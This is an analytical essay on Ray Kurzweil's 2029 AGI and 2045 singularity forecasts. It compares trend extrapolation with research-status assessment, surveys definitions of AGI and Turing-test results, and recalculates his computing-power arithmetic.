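# Kurzweil-style AGI dates and how to judge the state and pace of AGI research

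## What Kurzweil predicted and the two ways to judge it

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. This goal is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. He also predicts a much larger change in 2045, which he calls the singularity, when people will merge with their machines. He based both dates mainly on the growth of computing power. One way to judge whether 2029 is reasonable is to check that trend. Another is to assess the state of the research by looking at what AI systems do today, what they still lack, and how fast the gap is closing.

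Kurzweil came to prediction from engineering. HumanX's *Ray Kurzweil*, a speaker biography from an AI conference, credits him with the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, the first flat-bed scanner with a CCD sensor, and the first synthesizer that could recreate the sound of a grand piano. The biography is promotional, but he did build companies around these inventions, four of them by 1999.

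### The dates and how he has restated them

The 2029 date goes back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He wrote that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, though people would still argue about how machine and human intelligence compare. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in a 1950 paper. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

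In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for a machine passing the Turing test and added 2045 for the singularity. He predicted that by 2045, $1,000 would buy a billion times more computing power than all the human brains of 2005 combined. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. Vinge meant the point at which machines more intelligent than people drive progress ever faster and create even more intelligent machines. Kurzweil added the idea that people and computers would merge through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces.

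Several technology executives now use "singularity" for something that has already begun. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said much the same that year. Kahn reports that the signs at Stripe included a 50% rise in new sign-ups over the previous year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, means the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. These claims are about how fast things are changing, not about the event Kurzweil predicted for 2045, and someone could accept all of them and still doubt both of his dates.

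On 22 June 2024 Kurzweil emailed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of optimistic AI forecasts, to say that he still expected AGI by 2029. Marcus had thought the date had slipped to perhaps 2032 because of a remark about poetry that Kurzweil made to the journalist Steven Levy. Marcus (2024) published the correction: "I have not revised and not redefined my prediction of AGI". Kurzweil still defined AGI as AI that can do "any cognitive task an educated human can". His remark to Levy was about the best human poets, a higher bar that AI might take longer to reach. Marcus still predicted that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Three days after the email, Kurzweil's publisher released *The Singularity Is Nearer*, with both dates unchanged.

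"Not redefined" slightly overstates Kurzweil's consistency. In his 1999 and 2005 books he tied 2029 to a test of conversation, and in the email he tied it to every cognitive task an educated person can do. These standards are equivalent only if a machine would need all those abilities to pass a hard enough conversation test. Other people's definitions of AGI differ from his by more than these two differ from each other.

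Kurzweil has kept repeating the date. "AGI is going to happen, certainly by the latest, by 2029", he told the HumanX conference in San Francisco, according to Future Nexus' *HumanX* (2026). Cha (2026), in *Kurzweil: "Death from ageing will disappear after 2032"*, an article for the South Korean newspaper Kukmin Ilbo, dates the remark to 7 April. Cha reports that Kurzweil also said medical progress now gives back about four months of life for each year that passes, and will give back the full year by 2032. The invitation to a session with him at MIT on 4 May, Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, advertised a discussion of the world "when AGI arrives in 2029". The 86% is an admirer's figure, and his accuracy rate depends on who grades the predictions. In November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he spoke about people expanding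 their thinking through machines and named no year.

Kurzweil has kept the same date for 27 years. This is partly to his credit, since nobody can accuse him of pushing the deadline back as it came closer. But neither the long stretches of slow progress nor the recent rush has led him to change it, and we can't tell from the unchanged date alone whether the forecast is good or he has stopped responding to evidence.

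### Some terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only played chess. An AGI would have to handle any intellectual work, including problems unlike any in its training. The chatbots of 2026 fit neither description well. A single model can plan a holiday, summarise email and write software, which no narrow system could do. But Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) points out that such models still need supervision and make basic logical mistakes.

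Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A high score is good evidence that a system can do similar tasks but weaker evidence about everything else, and this difference causes much of the disagreement over how close AGI is.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Kurzweil's chart instead tracks price-performance, which is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. Training compute can grow even when price-performance doesn't, because a company can double its training compute by doubling its budget.

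Both quantities have tended to grow exponentially, which means they multiply by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Kurzweil told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that the computation a fixed sum buys had grown 75-quadrillion-fold over 81 years, at a steady exponential pace. Taken at face value, that is about 56 doublings, or one every 17 months.

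On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks flat for decades and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies instead of adding, it becomes a straight line. Extending that line can mislead, because growth that will later level off can look the same early on. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil's forecasts, argues that real growth follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts out like an exponential and then flattens. Kurzweil agrees that growth in each technology flattens, but he argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that a successor then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the overall trend continues.

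The last two terms describe forecasts. A forecaster's median year for AGI is the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose two people both give 2035. One is almost certain that AGI will come between 2032 and 2038. The other sees a one-in-five chance that it comes before 2030 and a one-in-five chance that it never comes. They disagree about most of what a planner would want to know, but you can see this only from the full probability distribution, which is the chance assigned to each year and to "never". Kurzweil gives a deadline rather than a median or a distribution, and in April 2026 he used the word "certainly" about it.

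### Extrapolating a trend and examining the research

Kurzweil's explanation of his 2029 date is a clear example of extrapolation. He told Science Friday that he figured human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that the trend would reach that level in 2029. "We're right on that track", he added. A forecaster who argues this way needs a quantity that has grown steadily, a level of that quantity that represents human ability, and some reason to think that reaching that level will produce the ability.

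Extrapolating the computing trend is appealing because anyone can redraw the line, and the forecaster's mood has little effect on the answer. The weak point is the step from having enough computation to having a mind that uses it. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that computing capacity alone would not produce artificial intelligence, and he expected brain scanning to help supply a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Large language models had arrived by then instead, and they learn from enormous quantities of text and owe very little to brain scans. If the computing trend held and the software arrived by another route, as someone who still believes in the 2029 date can say, the original argument no longer explains why that date should be right.

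Judging by research status means starting from the systems themselves. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, did this in an interview in April 2026, the same month Kurzweil spoke at HumanX. He named problems that researchers still have to solve before AGI, which Tom's Guide goes through. Current models do not automatically update what they know when they meet something new. They lose track of important information over long conversations and tasks. Their reasoning is uneven, so a model that solves a difficult mathematics problem may then make an elementary mistake. A forecast built on such a list has no trend line to update and depends on expert judgement about whether the list is complete and how long each item will take.

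Hassabis's estimates show how the two methods can disagree. In December 2025 he said that AGI could still be five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. Kurzweil's line gave 2029 then and has not changed since. By May 2026 Hassabis was talking about 2030 or perhaps sooner, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide attributes part of this change to progress with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

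Hassabis does seem to have moved toward Kurzweil's date, but the size of the shift is uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that earlier in 2026 the magazine gave his estimate as three to five years, while other outlets cite longer windows. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously, which is a reason to discount it slightly as a forecast. He may also be forecasting a different event from Kurzweil. He has proposed a test in which a system that knows only what people knew up to 1911 must work out general relativity by itself. Very few educated humans could do that, so even if both men named the same year, Hassabis would be predicting a much harder achievement.

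Even when the two methods give the same year, different evidence should change each forecast. If chips stopped getting cheaper, Kurzweil's line would bend and his date would lose its support, but Hassabis might keep his date if his researchers had just solved continuous learning. If nobody solved continuous learning in the next two years, Hassabis would presumably push his date back, while Kurzweil's line would not change.

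### How people received the date, and how long it has left

In the 2000s, many of the small group of researchers working directly towards AGI found Kurzweil's date of 2029 plausible, while most AI researchers rejected it. There is little written evidence of this split. Ben Goertzel, one of the AGI researchers, replied to Kurzweil's critics in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He found the computer scientist Drew McDermott's arguments against a singularity driven by repeated AI self-improvement unconvincing. He concluded that Kurzweil had fleshed out one plausible future very well, in which human-level AI first arrives through emulation of the human brain. Goertzel thought it just as possible to get there through AIs that are unlike humans and operate in virtual worlds. His conclusion supports Kurzweil's scenario rather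 than his date, which is much harder to defend.

The best-known source for the majority view is Kurzweil himself. In a talk reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, he recalled that Stanford organised a conference in 2000 because of his prediction, and that several hundred AI experts came. About 80% of them agreed that AGI would arrive, he said, but thought it would take a hundred years. He was recalling a meeting about his own forecast decades later, so his account is no substitute for a survey. If it is roughly right, the experts disagreed with him far more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it was possible.

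The physicist Paul Davies criticized the 2005 book in *Nature*, writing that "the key point about exponential growth is that it never lasts". Another critic, the neuroscientist David Linden, accepted that people would one day understand the brain fully, but not on Kurzweil's timetable, because data about the brain might be growing exponentially while insight grew only linearly. He pointed to genetics, where sequencing had become vastly cheaper but understanding had advanced slowly. This was a strong criticism of the brain-scanning route, and it has held up. It applies much less to language models, because their makers never needed to understand the brain.

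As of the end of November 2026, Kurzweil's deadline is about three years away if "by 2029" means by the end of that year, or a little over two years away if it means before that year begins.

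## Deciding what would count as AGI

Judging whether AGI arrived by 2029 requires first agreeing on what counts as AGI, and that choice can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work, but the researchers are unlikely to have expected that to take 69 years, so some of the gap must come from the wording. According to the review, even with one definition, changing how the survey frames the question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years.

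Kurzweil's standard in his 2024 email to Marcus, "any cognitive task an educated human can", could mean whatever one typical graduate can do, or whatever any educated person can do. On the second reading, one machine has to match the chemist, the tax lawyer and the translator. His remark about poets excludes only the very best performers. He named no judge and no list of tasks. He also gave no success rate, which matters because an accountant who got one tax return in ten wrong would not keep the job. He set no limit on cost either, so a system that used $10,000 of computing to do an hour of clerical work would qualify. Because the standard covers only cognitive tasks, his date does not depend on progress in robotics.

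With a definition this loose, Kurzweil and Marcus could look at the same machine on the last day of 2029 and each honestly claim to have won. To prevent that, a definition has to specify who decides, whether cost and reliability count, and whether physical work counts. Whoever writes it should also check whether a system could meet the definition without having the ability it is supposed to describe.

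### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil agreed to something much more exact in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money, which *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts at $20,000.

The two men had to write most of the rules themselves, because Turing had specified so little. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games with language models, points out that the figures often quoted as his pass mark, five minutes of conversation and a 70% identification rate, come from a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was based on a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. Turing asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

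*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) contains the rules of the bet. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on a three-person committee or appoint someone in their place, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who must be strangers to the judges. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each foil for two hours apiece, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may all invent their life stories.

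The computer must meet two requirements. Each judge calls each candidate human or machine, and the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. The ranking closes a loophole, since the general rules do not stop a judge from calling all four candidates human. If two judges did that but ranked the computer last, it would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because its median rank would be 1.

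The computer can cost any amount, and it never has to do anything physical. A machine might win on a technicality by imitating a person very well without being able to do what the person can do. Kurzweil and Kapor partly anticipated this by allowing themselves, or the committee if either man is unavailable, to change the general rules if these prove unfair, unworkable or inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. This safeguard is sensible, but a dispute about what intelligence is could lead to the rules being reopened just as a machine seemed about to win.

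The first false alarm came in 2014, when organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed nothing on his bet with Kurzweil, because the conversations had lasted five minutes and the chatbot had needed to fool only 30% of the judges. Kurzweil agreed that it fell short, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

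### What the recent Turing tests found

Language models have since done far better than Goostman. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments they first circulated in 2025. A judge chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time, and after five minutes had to pick the person. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 undergraduates took part in the first study and 158 online participants in the second. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

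Those rates depended on the researchers prompting the model to play an introverted young person fluent in internet slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Judges picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. GPT-5 reached 59% and LLaMa stayed at 56%, so tripling the time did not help the judges much. Judges tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the problem-solving abilities he thinks Turing had in mind.

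A test in Finland weakens the objection that the researchers did part of the model's work by writing its persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and let it write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail, because models learn from much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were too unsure to count. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and judgments based on this were wrong more often than right.

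The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, which is closer to the length the bet requires, but judges asked only about five questions each on average while also answering another judge's questions. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With only 36 games, the judges could have been right 23 times and the model would still have passed.

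This is good evidence that models can pass as people in short text conversations, but none of it meets the rules of the bet. Two hours with each candidate is far longer than 15 minutes split between two. The judges in the experiments were students, database volunteers and paid online participants, whereas Kapor's side will help choose the judges for the bet and can push for people who know how to expose a language model. The choice of judges probably matters. The undergraduates in the American study did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. Picking the human out of a pair is also easier to get wrong than judging four candidates separately and ranking them.

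The bet's published rules also do not specify how the results of the three or more trials in a session combine. Suppose, ignoring the ranking, that each judge independently had a 59% chance of taking the computer for a human, a figure borrowed from GPT-5 for illustration. The computer would then convince at least two of three judges in about 63% of trials. Its chance of succeeding in all three trials would be about 25%, in at least two about 70%, and in at least one about 95%. The committee could practically decide the bet by choosing among these readings, so it ought to choose before anyone runs a session.

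In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet. In October 2025, they gave the computer an 85% chance of passing the test before 2030.

### Metaculus's checklists

Two other Metaculus questions replace the single test with a list. The question now known as "weakly general AI" first appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It has four requirements, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

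- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
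- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system must do all of this and be able to explain its reasoning, so a company cannot combine four specialised programs. It could still train one model on these four tasks in particular, and that model might be no more general than the one before it. The SAT rule, on the other hand, could disqualify a model that is excellent at mathematics just because it had read ten old exams.

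The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges instructed to expose the machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. In Manifold's copy, it needs to average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject. It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

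Developers can get either question resolved positively by making a "confident credible statement" that their system qualifies, without demonstrating it. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two experts he chooses can vote on it. On the harder question, a system needs to pass the Turing test and complete the assembly only once each, so one that usually fails the assembly could still qualify. Cost is not a criterion in either question. Metaculus still listed both as open in July 2026.

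### Targets based on human workers

Some forecasters instead compare AI with people at work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is much harder to meet than Kurzweil's "educated human", and falling short in a single occupation could delay the date. The institute asked when most members of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists, so the panel would in effect decide by vote.

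High-level machine intelligence, the target in the 2023 survey, covers physical tasks too. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, also required machines to do each task more cheaply than human workers, a condition Kurzweil never set. But the group was collecting opinions, and it appointed nobody to decide when the target had been met.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has two milestones that concern AI companies alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Human engineers could still be contributing a great deal at that point, as long as the company would lose even more by giving up the AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines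 the superhuman AI researcher milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

Both milestones include cost and reliability indirectly, because a company would weigh them before choosing. But a company can keep its engineers and its AI, so it doesn't have to choose, and outsiders must guess what it would do or trust what it tells them.

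| Target | Who decides | Cost and reliability | Physical work | Main technicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2024 wording | Nobody named | Neither mentioned | No | Picking a lenient list of tasks |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Three judges, chosen by a committee | No cost limit; must convince over two-hour interviews | No | Good imitation without matching ability |
| Weakly general AI | Demonstration or developers' statement; a vote if disputed | No cost limit; fixed scores | No | Training for the four tests |
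| First general AI system | Demonstration, developers' statement or a vote | No cost limit; one success is enough for two of the tests | Yes, one model car | Success on the best day only |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of an expert panel | Reliability implied by the comparison with professionals | Mostly excluded | Panel members reading "better" differently |
| High-level machine intelligence | Nobody named | Must be cheaper than people | Yes | One trivial task blocking it |
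| Automated coder | The company, hypothetically | Both, indirectly | No | Claims about a choice nobody faces |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company, hypothetically | Both, indirectly | No | Claims about a choice nobody faces |

### One model against all eight targets

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, can serve as the leading model of late 2026. A target counts as met if public evidence shows that the model meets every condition, and as not met if a required result is missing or a known weakness rules it out. It counts as undecidable if outsiders cannot get the information needed to judge it.

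Astra probably does not qualify as AGI under Kurzweil's definition. A single task that educated people can do and the model can't is enough to disqualify it, and a likely candidate is continuous learning, which Hassabis included in his April list of unsolved problems. He made that list before Astra came out, but in October he still thought AGI was years away. Proving that a model had met the definition would be much harder, since there is no agreed list of tasks to complete.

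The bet is also unmet, because we know of no session held under its rules. We can infer little about Astra from that, and it might well pass. The "first general AI system" question is unmet because there has been no public demonstration with the model car. The standard for high-level machine intelligence is unmet because of physical work more generally.

AI research is a useful occupation to check against the Forecasting Research Institute's target because it is mainly non-physical and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it. Lifland and colleagues model the "research taste" of AI systems, roughly their judgement about which experiments are worth running. In the median case of one version of the model, the AI of September 2026 matches a median researcher. This is a model estimate, not a test of Astra, but if it is about right, AI has not reached the 90th percentile in this occupation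 and the target is not met. In November the same forecasters still expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so in their view that milestone has not been met.

Whether two targets have been met cannot be decided. For weakly general AI, the answer depends partly on how many SAT exams were in Astra's training data, which outsiders cannot count. For the automated coder, it depends on what OpenAI would do if it had to give up either its engineers or its AI.

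Six targets are therefore not met, two are undecidable, and none is met. Someone who wanted to announce AGI could still read "Turing test" in Kurzweil's 1999 wording as a five-minute chat, a test GPT-4.5 passed before Astra existed.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions of AGI explain some, but not all, of the disagreement among forecasters. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The review's key findings don't include an estimate of how much of the disagreement definitions explain. Language models also drafted most of the text, which human researchers checked and revised, so the conclusion is better treated as a summary of the field than as a new measurement.

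At the AI Futures Project in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. They use the same definition and the same basic model, so the two-year gap comes from something else. Settling the definition would still be worthwhile, because it would show how much real disagreement remained.

This would be fairly easy to do for Kurzweil's date. He and Marcus could agree today on a claim such as "By 31 December 2029, one AI system will complete at least 95% of 200 tasks without human help, for no more than a graduate would charge." A panel that both men accept would draw the tasks from the work of graduates in twenty non-physical professions and keep them secret until the test. The numbers are only illustrative. Marcus might want 99%, and Kurzweil might object that no educated person could manage all twenty professions, but they could argue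 about that before the deadline instead of after it.

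## Recalculating a date from computing power

Anyone can repeat the calculation behind Kurzweil's 2029 date using an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, the amount of computation $1,000 buys, and the rate at which that amount grows. Since 2001 Kurzweil has changed his brain estimate and his description of the growth rate but kept the date, so repeating the calculation shows how firmly it supports 2029.

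### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explained why he expected computing to keep getting cheaper. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, so better computers help them design better computers. People also spend more on computing as calculations get cheaper, which speeds up progress further. He thought the shrinking of transistors on flat chips (Moore's law) would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over as the sixth computing technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

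His evidence was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought in constant dollars. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would have made a straight line. By his figures, which he also gave in Scientific American, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

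He backed this up with a small mathematical model. The computing power that a fixed sum buys (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. So dW/dt = kW, which gives ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth accelerate, he added spending on computing (N), assumed that it rises exponentially, and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. With C as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data is:

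log₁₀(C) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for the year 2000 and reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ (20 million billion) late in 2023.

The model assumes that a given addition to knowledge adds the same amount of computing power, however much people already know. Kurzweil thought this conservative, because separate innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. But if the easy improvements run out and designers need more research for each further doubling, growth will be slower than his equations predict. The "law" is a pattern in historical data with a plausible explanation, and the natural way to test it is to check whether later data fit.

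### From a brain to a year

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had published an earlier version of the calculation in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computing power a machine would need to do the work of the retina, scaled that up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by 2030. A decade later he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and moved the date into the 2020s.

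Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 1999 and 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he compared several estimates and settled on 10¹⁶. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he used 10¹⁴, which is 200 times lower than his 1999 estimate and the same as the figure Moravec had reached in the 1990s.

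All of these guesses are defensible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 and thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was probably enough to match the brain, though he considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. In *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out a complication: some research suggests that dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, do computing of their own. He also noted that an AI might need more or less computation than the brain, since software might use it less or more efficiently than neurons do.

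A quantity that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand seems useless for setting a date. Exponential growth makes it less damaging than it looks, as the formula for the date shows:

arrival year = start year + doubling time × log₂(required computation ÷ computation affordable at the start)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the computing power people can afford and the amount they need. A millionfold gap is 19.9 doublings, which take about 20 years at one doubling a year and about 40 years at one every two years. If the brain turns out to need ten times more computation than expected, the date moves later by only the time it takes for 3.3 doublings. Kurzweil made the same point in 2001 to defend his brain estimate.

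An error in the doubling time is much worse, because it scales the whole interval. In Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, about one eight-millionth of his estimate for the brain. Closing that gap takes 22.9 doublings. At one doubling a year, it closes in 2023, the year he gave. If each doubling takes 18 months, it closes in 2034, and if each takes two and a half years, it closes in 2057.

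### What the hardware did

In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a Next Big Idea Club summary of his 2024 book, Kurzweil put the latest figure at half a trillion calculations per second per constant dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. He gave Science Friday a lower figure, 135 billion per dollar, but of the two, half a trillion fits the 75-quadrillion-fold increase he also claimed there. His 2001 formula gives 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in 2024, about 46 times the higher of these figures.

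Growth stayed very fast, but the shortfall arose because it did not accelerate as Kurzweil expected. By his own numbers, price-performance doubled about 17.6 times between 2000 and 2024, or once every 16 months. His formula predicted that the doubling time would shrink from about 14 months to 11 over that period. His description has changed to match. In 2001 he stressed that his data points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but he now tells interviewers that they do.

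Other measurements suggest somewhat slower growth. Recent estimates for AI chips put the growth in computing power per dollar at 35 to 60% a year, a doubling every 18 to 28 months. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a calculation. Chipmakers quote their highest speeds for arithmetic on very short numbers, which is precise enough for neural networks but not for most scientific computing, so a long historical chart can count simpler operations for new chips than for old ones. Kurzweil anticipated this in 2001, when he assumed that neural-network calculations would cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones.

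The table shows when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computation, starting from his 2024 figure of 5 × 10¹⁴. The 18-month column uses his average rate since 1939, and the last column uses a slower rate, like those measured for AI hardware.

| Kurzweil's brain estimate | When he expected $1,000 to buy it | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (1999 and 2001) | About 2023, in the 2001 essay | 2032 | 2037 |
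| 10¹⁶ (2005) | Around 2020 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 10¹⁴ (2024) | Already reached | About 2020 | 2018 |

In 2005 Kurzweil expected hardware to match the brain around 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, which left about nine years for the software to catch up. By the estimate of the brain's computing power he used then, the hardware is about ten years late. By his 2024 estimate it arrived on time, but only because that estimate is a hundred times lower. The lower estimate may well be right. Even so, the calculation is now little help in judging the 2029 date, because the hardware either matched the brain years ago or will match it after 2029, depending on which estimate we use.

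The "trillion calculations per second" that he mentioned to Science Friday doesn't support the date either. At his average rate, $1,000 bought that much computing power around 2010, and $1 would buy it by about 2026. He may have misspoken.

### The further step to 2045

AI Impacts, in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed how Kurzweil got from there to 2045 in his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's purchases would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together was also 10²⁶, from ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each. He didn't call this the singularity, because he judged that it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and a year's purchases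 would come to a billion times the capacity of all human brains. That was his singularity. (People often quote the billion as what $1,000 will buy, but it refers to a whole year's production.)

AI Impacts could not see why a billion should be the threshold. A machine population equal to humanity might already transform the world, in which case the date should be the early 2030s. They also noted that Kurzweil compared the hardware produced in a year with the total stock of human brains, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

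The slower growth rate delays the date far more. Going from 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ takes 37.5 doublings, which at 18 months each would take until about 2080. If we apply his lower brain estimate to all ten billion people, the target falls to 10²⁴ and the date becomes about 2070. His 2045 date would hold only if growth started accelerating again, perhaps because AI began designing the chips. That is possible, but the historical chart doesn't support it, so he would need a new argument.

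### Whether enough hardware brings the intelligence

Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone was not enough for human-level intelligence, and the history of supercomputers supports this. He forecast that they would match one human brain by 2010. In 2011, Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his 2005 estimate of the brain's capacity, so he was about a year out. But the owners of such machines did not yet know how to make them think, and used them to model things like weather and proteins. Since the hardware arrived nearly on time without the intelligence, the 2029 date must depend on his account of where the software would come from.

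He expected most of it to come from the brain. Researchers would first slice and scan frozen brains, and by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of living ones and record every relevant detail. Engineers would then copy the brain's design. His precedent was the Human Genome Project. Critics had expected it to take thousands of years at its early sequencing speeds, but it finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule. In the 2005 book he added that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that working models closely followed the data.

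AI Impacts pointed out that Kurzweil said understanding of the brain was growing exponentially but never measured it in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. An exponential trend gives a date only if we know where we are on it and how far we have to go. Kurzweil had rough numbers for both in the case of computing power, but neither for understanding the brain, so the argument gives no reason to prefer 2029 to 2049.

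Drew McDermott went further in 2006, arguing that even a complete brain scan would not explain intelligence. We could load a brain into a computer and watch every simulated neuron fire, and still not know which of those events made it intelligent. According to Proulx (2007), McDermott also complained that Kurzweil had offered no proof that a singularity was coming.

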